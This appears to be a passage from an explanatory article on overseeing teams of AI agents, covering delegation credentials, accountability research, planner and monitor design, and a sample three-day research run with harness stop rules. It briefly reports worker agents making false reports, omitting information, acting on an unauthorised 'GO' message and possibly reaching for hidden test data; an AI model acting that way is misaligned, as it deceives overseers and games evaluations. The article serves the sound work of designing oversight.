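A signed digital credential could show a worker model whether a person is responsible for its brief. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes one that ties an agent to the person responsible for it. The credential lists what the agent can do and for how long, and the person can revoke it early. The credential uses an existing standard for verifiable credentials from the W3C, the body that sets web standards.

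A harness that required a credential would not have acted on the "GO" message in the July incident. Each worker's credential should allow no more than the planner's and expire when the planner's does. A credential's signature proves who gave permission, but the permission itself may still be unwise.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that a small misunderstanding or a harmful request can pass all the way down a long chain of delegation if every agent complies without thinking. In organisations, the range of orders that staff carry out this way is called the "zone of indifference". They want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person, even when the request breaks no rule. They also warn that a large difference in ability can discourage the junior party from objecting. Teams that pair a strong planner with cheaper workers have such a difference by design, but the idea comes from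 aviation and medicine and still needs testing on cheap worker models.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formal method for dividing accountability among the agents in a chain. This could help engineers find the faulty step, but it wouldn't make agents more careful, though it might have that effect on people. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a scientist takes care partly because a mistake could affect her future. An AI agent has no comparable reason to take care, and its mistakes affect the people around it instead. A named person or company should therefore remain responsible, however many agents took part.

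Common rules are still developing. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

### Can the planner oversee its workers?

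The planner is the obvious first check on its workers because it has the goal and already reads their reports. It can catch false reports, as the main agents did in the paper-writing study, but it can't detect what a report leaves out. It may also accept a worker's mistake because the planner's own instructions caused it.

Models can also be too trusting when they judge other models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis of the July incident was "very credulous".

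A planner can judge its workers' results, but it shouldn't be able to raise their limits, approve irreversible steps or switch off the monitor that checks it. That monitor should be separate from the planner, with access to the full record and the power to stop the run. It should treat the planner's explanations as claims to check, not as instructions. If another model checks the monitor, that model needs checking too, so ordinary software or people have to do some of the checks.

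The planner usually uses only a small share of the tokens, as in most of Cursor's SQLite runs, so people can watch it much more closely than the workers. A person could read all of the planner's briefs and decisions, then sample the workers' records.

The planner is usually the most capable model in the team, and OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In December, OpenAI proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability limit. For the first limit, it wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

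### A three-day run

Suppose a research group's model correctly identifies 81% of birds from sound recordings, and the group wants to reach 85%. A frontier model will direct up to four cheaper worker models for 72 hours. The numbers are illustrative.

The goal file requires the team either to score 85% on recordings the agents never see or to report what it tried and why that failed. A scoring program on a separate machine accepts one submission a day. The team can spend $450 on models and use 210 hours of GPU time, but no more than a third of either in a day. Workers can't start other workers.

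| Role | Can read | Can change | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Goal, reports and logs | Plan and briefs | None |
| Reading worker | Research papers | Its own notes | Approved sites only |
| Coding worker | Code and training recordings | Its own copy of the code | None |
| Analysis worker | Logs and practice scores | Its own report | None |

The harness starts the training jobs, keeps the records and enforces the rules. A separate monitor reads the full record. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost, which would be about $90 if the team spent its whole model budget.

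A person checks the three-day run for half an hour after 24 hours and again after 48, so the planner works unattended for only a day at a time. At each checkpoint, the person reads the planner's decisions, the hidden score and two worker records chosen at random. For every approach the planner has abandoned, the person also judges whether the experiment was good enough to rule it out. If nobody confirms that the run should continue, current training jobs finish but no new ones start.

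Between checkpoints, the harness follows fixed rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A worker has three actions refused | Pause the worker and alert the person on call |
| An agent tries to reach the hidden recordings | Stop the whole team and cancel its credentials |
| The monitor stops responding | Stop the whole team |
| A training job writes nothing to its log for 30 minutes | End the job and tell the planner |
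| The practice score hasn't improved for 18 hours | Give the question to a new worker with no record of earlier attempts |
| The day's budget runs out | Start nothing new until the next checkpoint |

Nothing leaves the group's computers during the run. Afterwards, a person retrains the best model with new random seeds, tests it on recordings from another season and checks ten claims in the planner's final report against the logs. The group decides whether to publish only after these checks.

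Setting this up and checking the result might take a person a day, on top of the two checkpoints and three nights on call. For a $450 run, the person's time could easily cost more than the models. The group could reuse most of the setup for later runs, but it would still need someone who knows enough about bird recordings to spot a badly designed experiment in half an hour.
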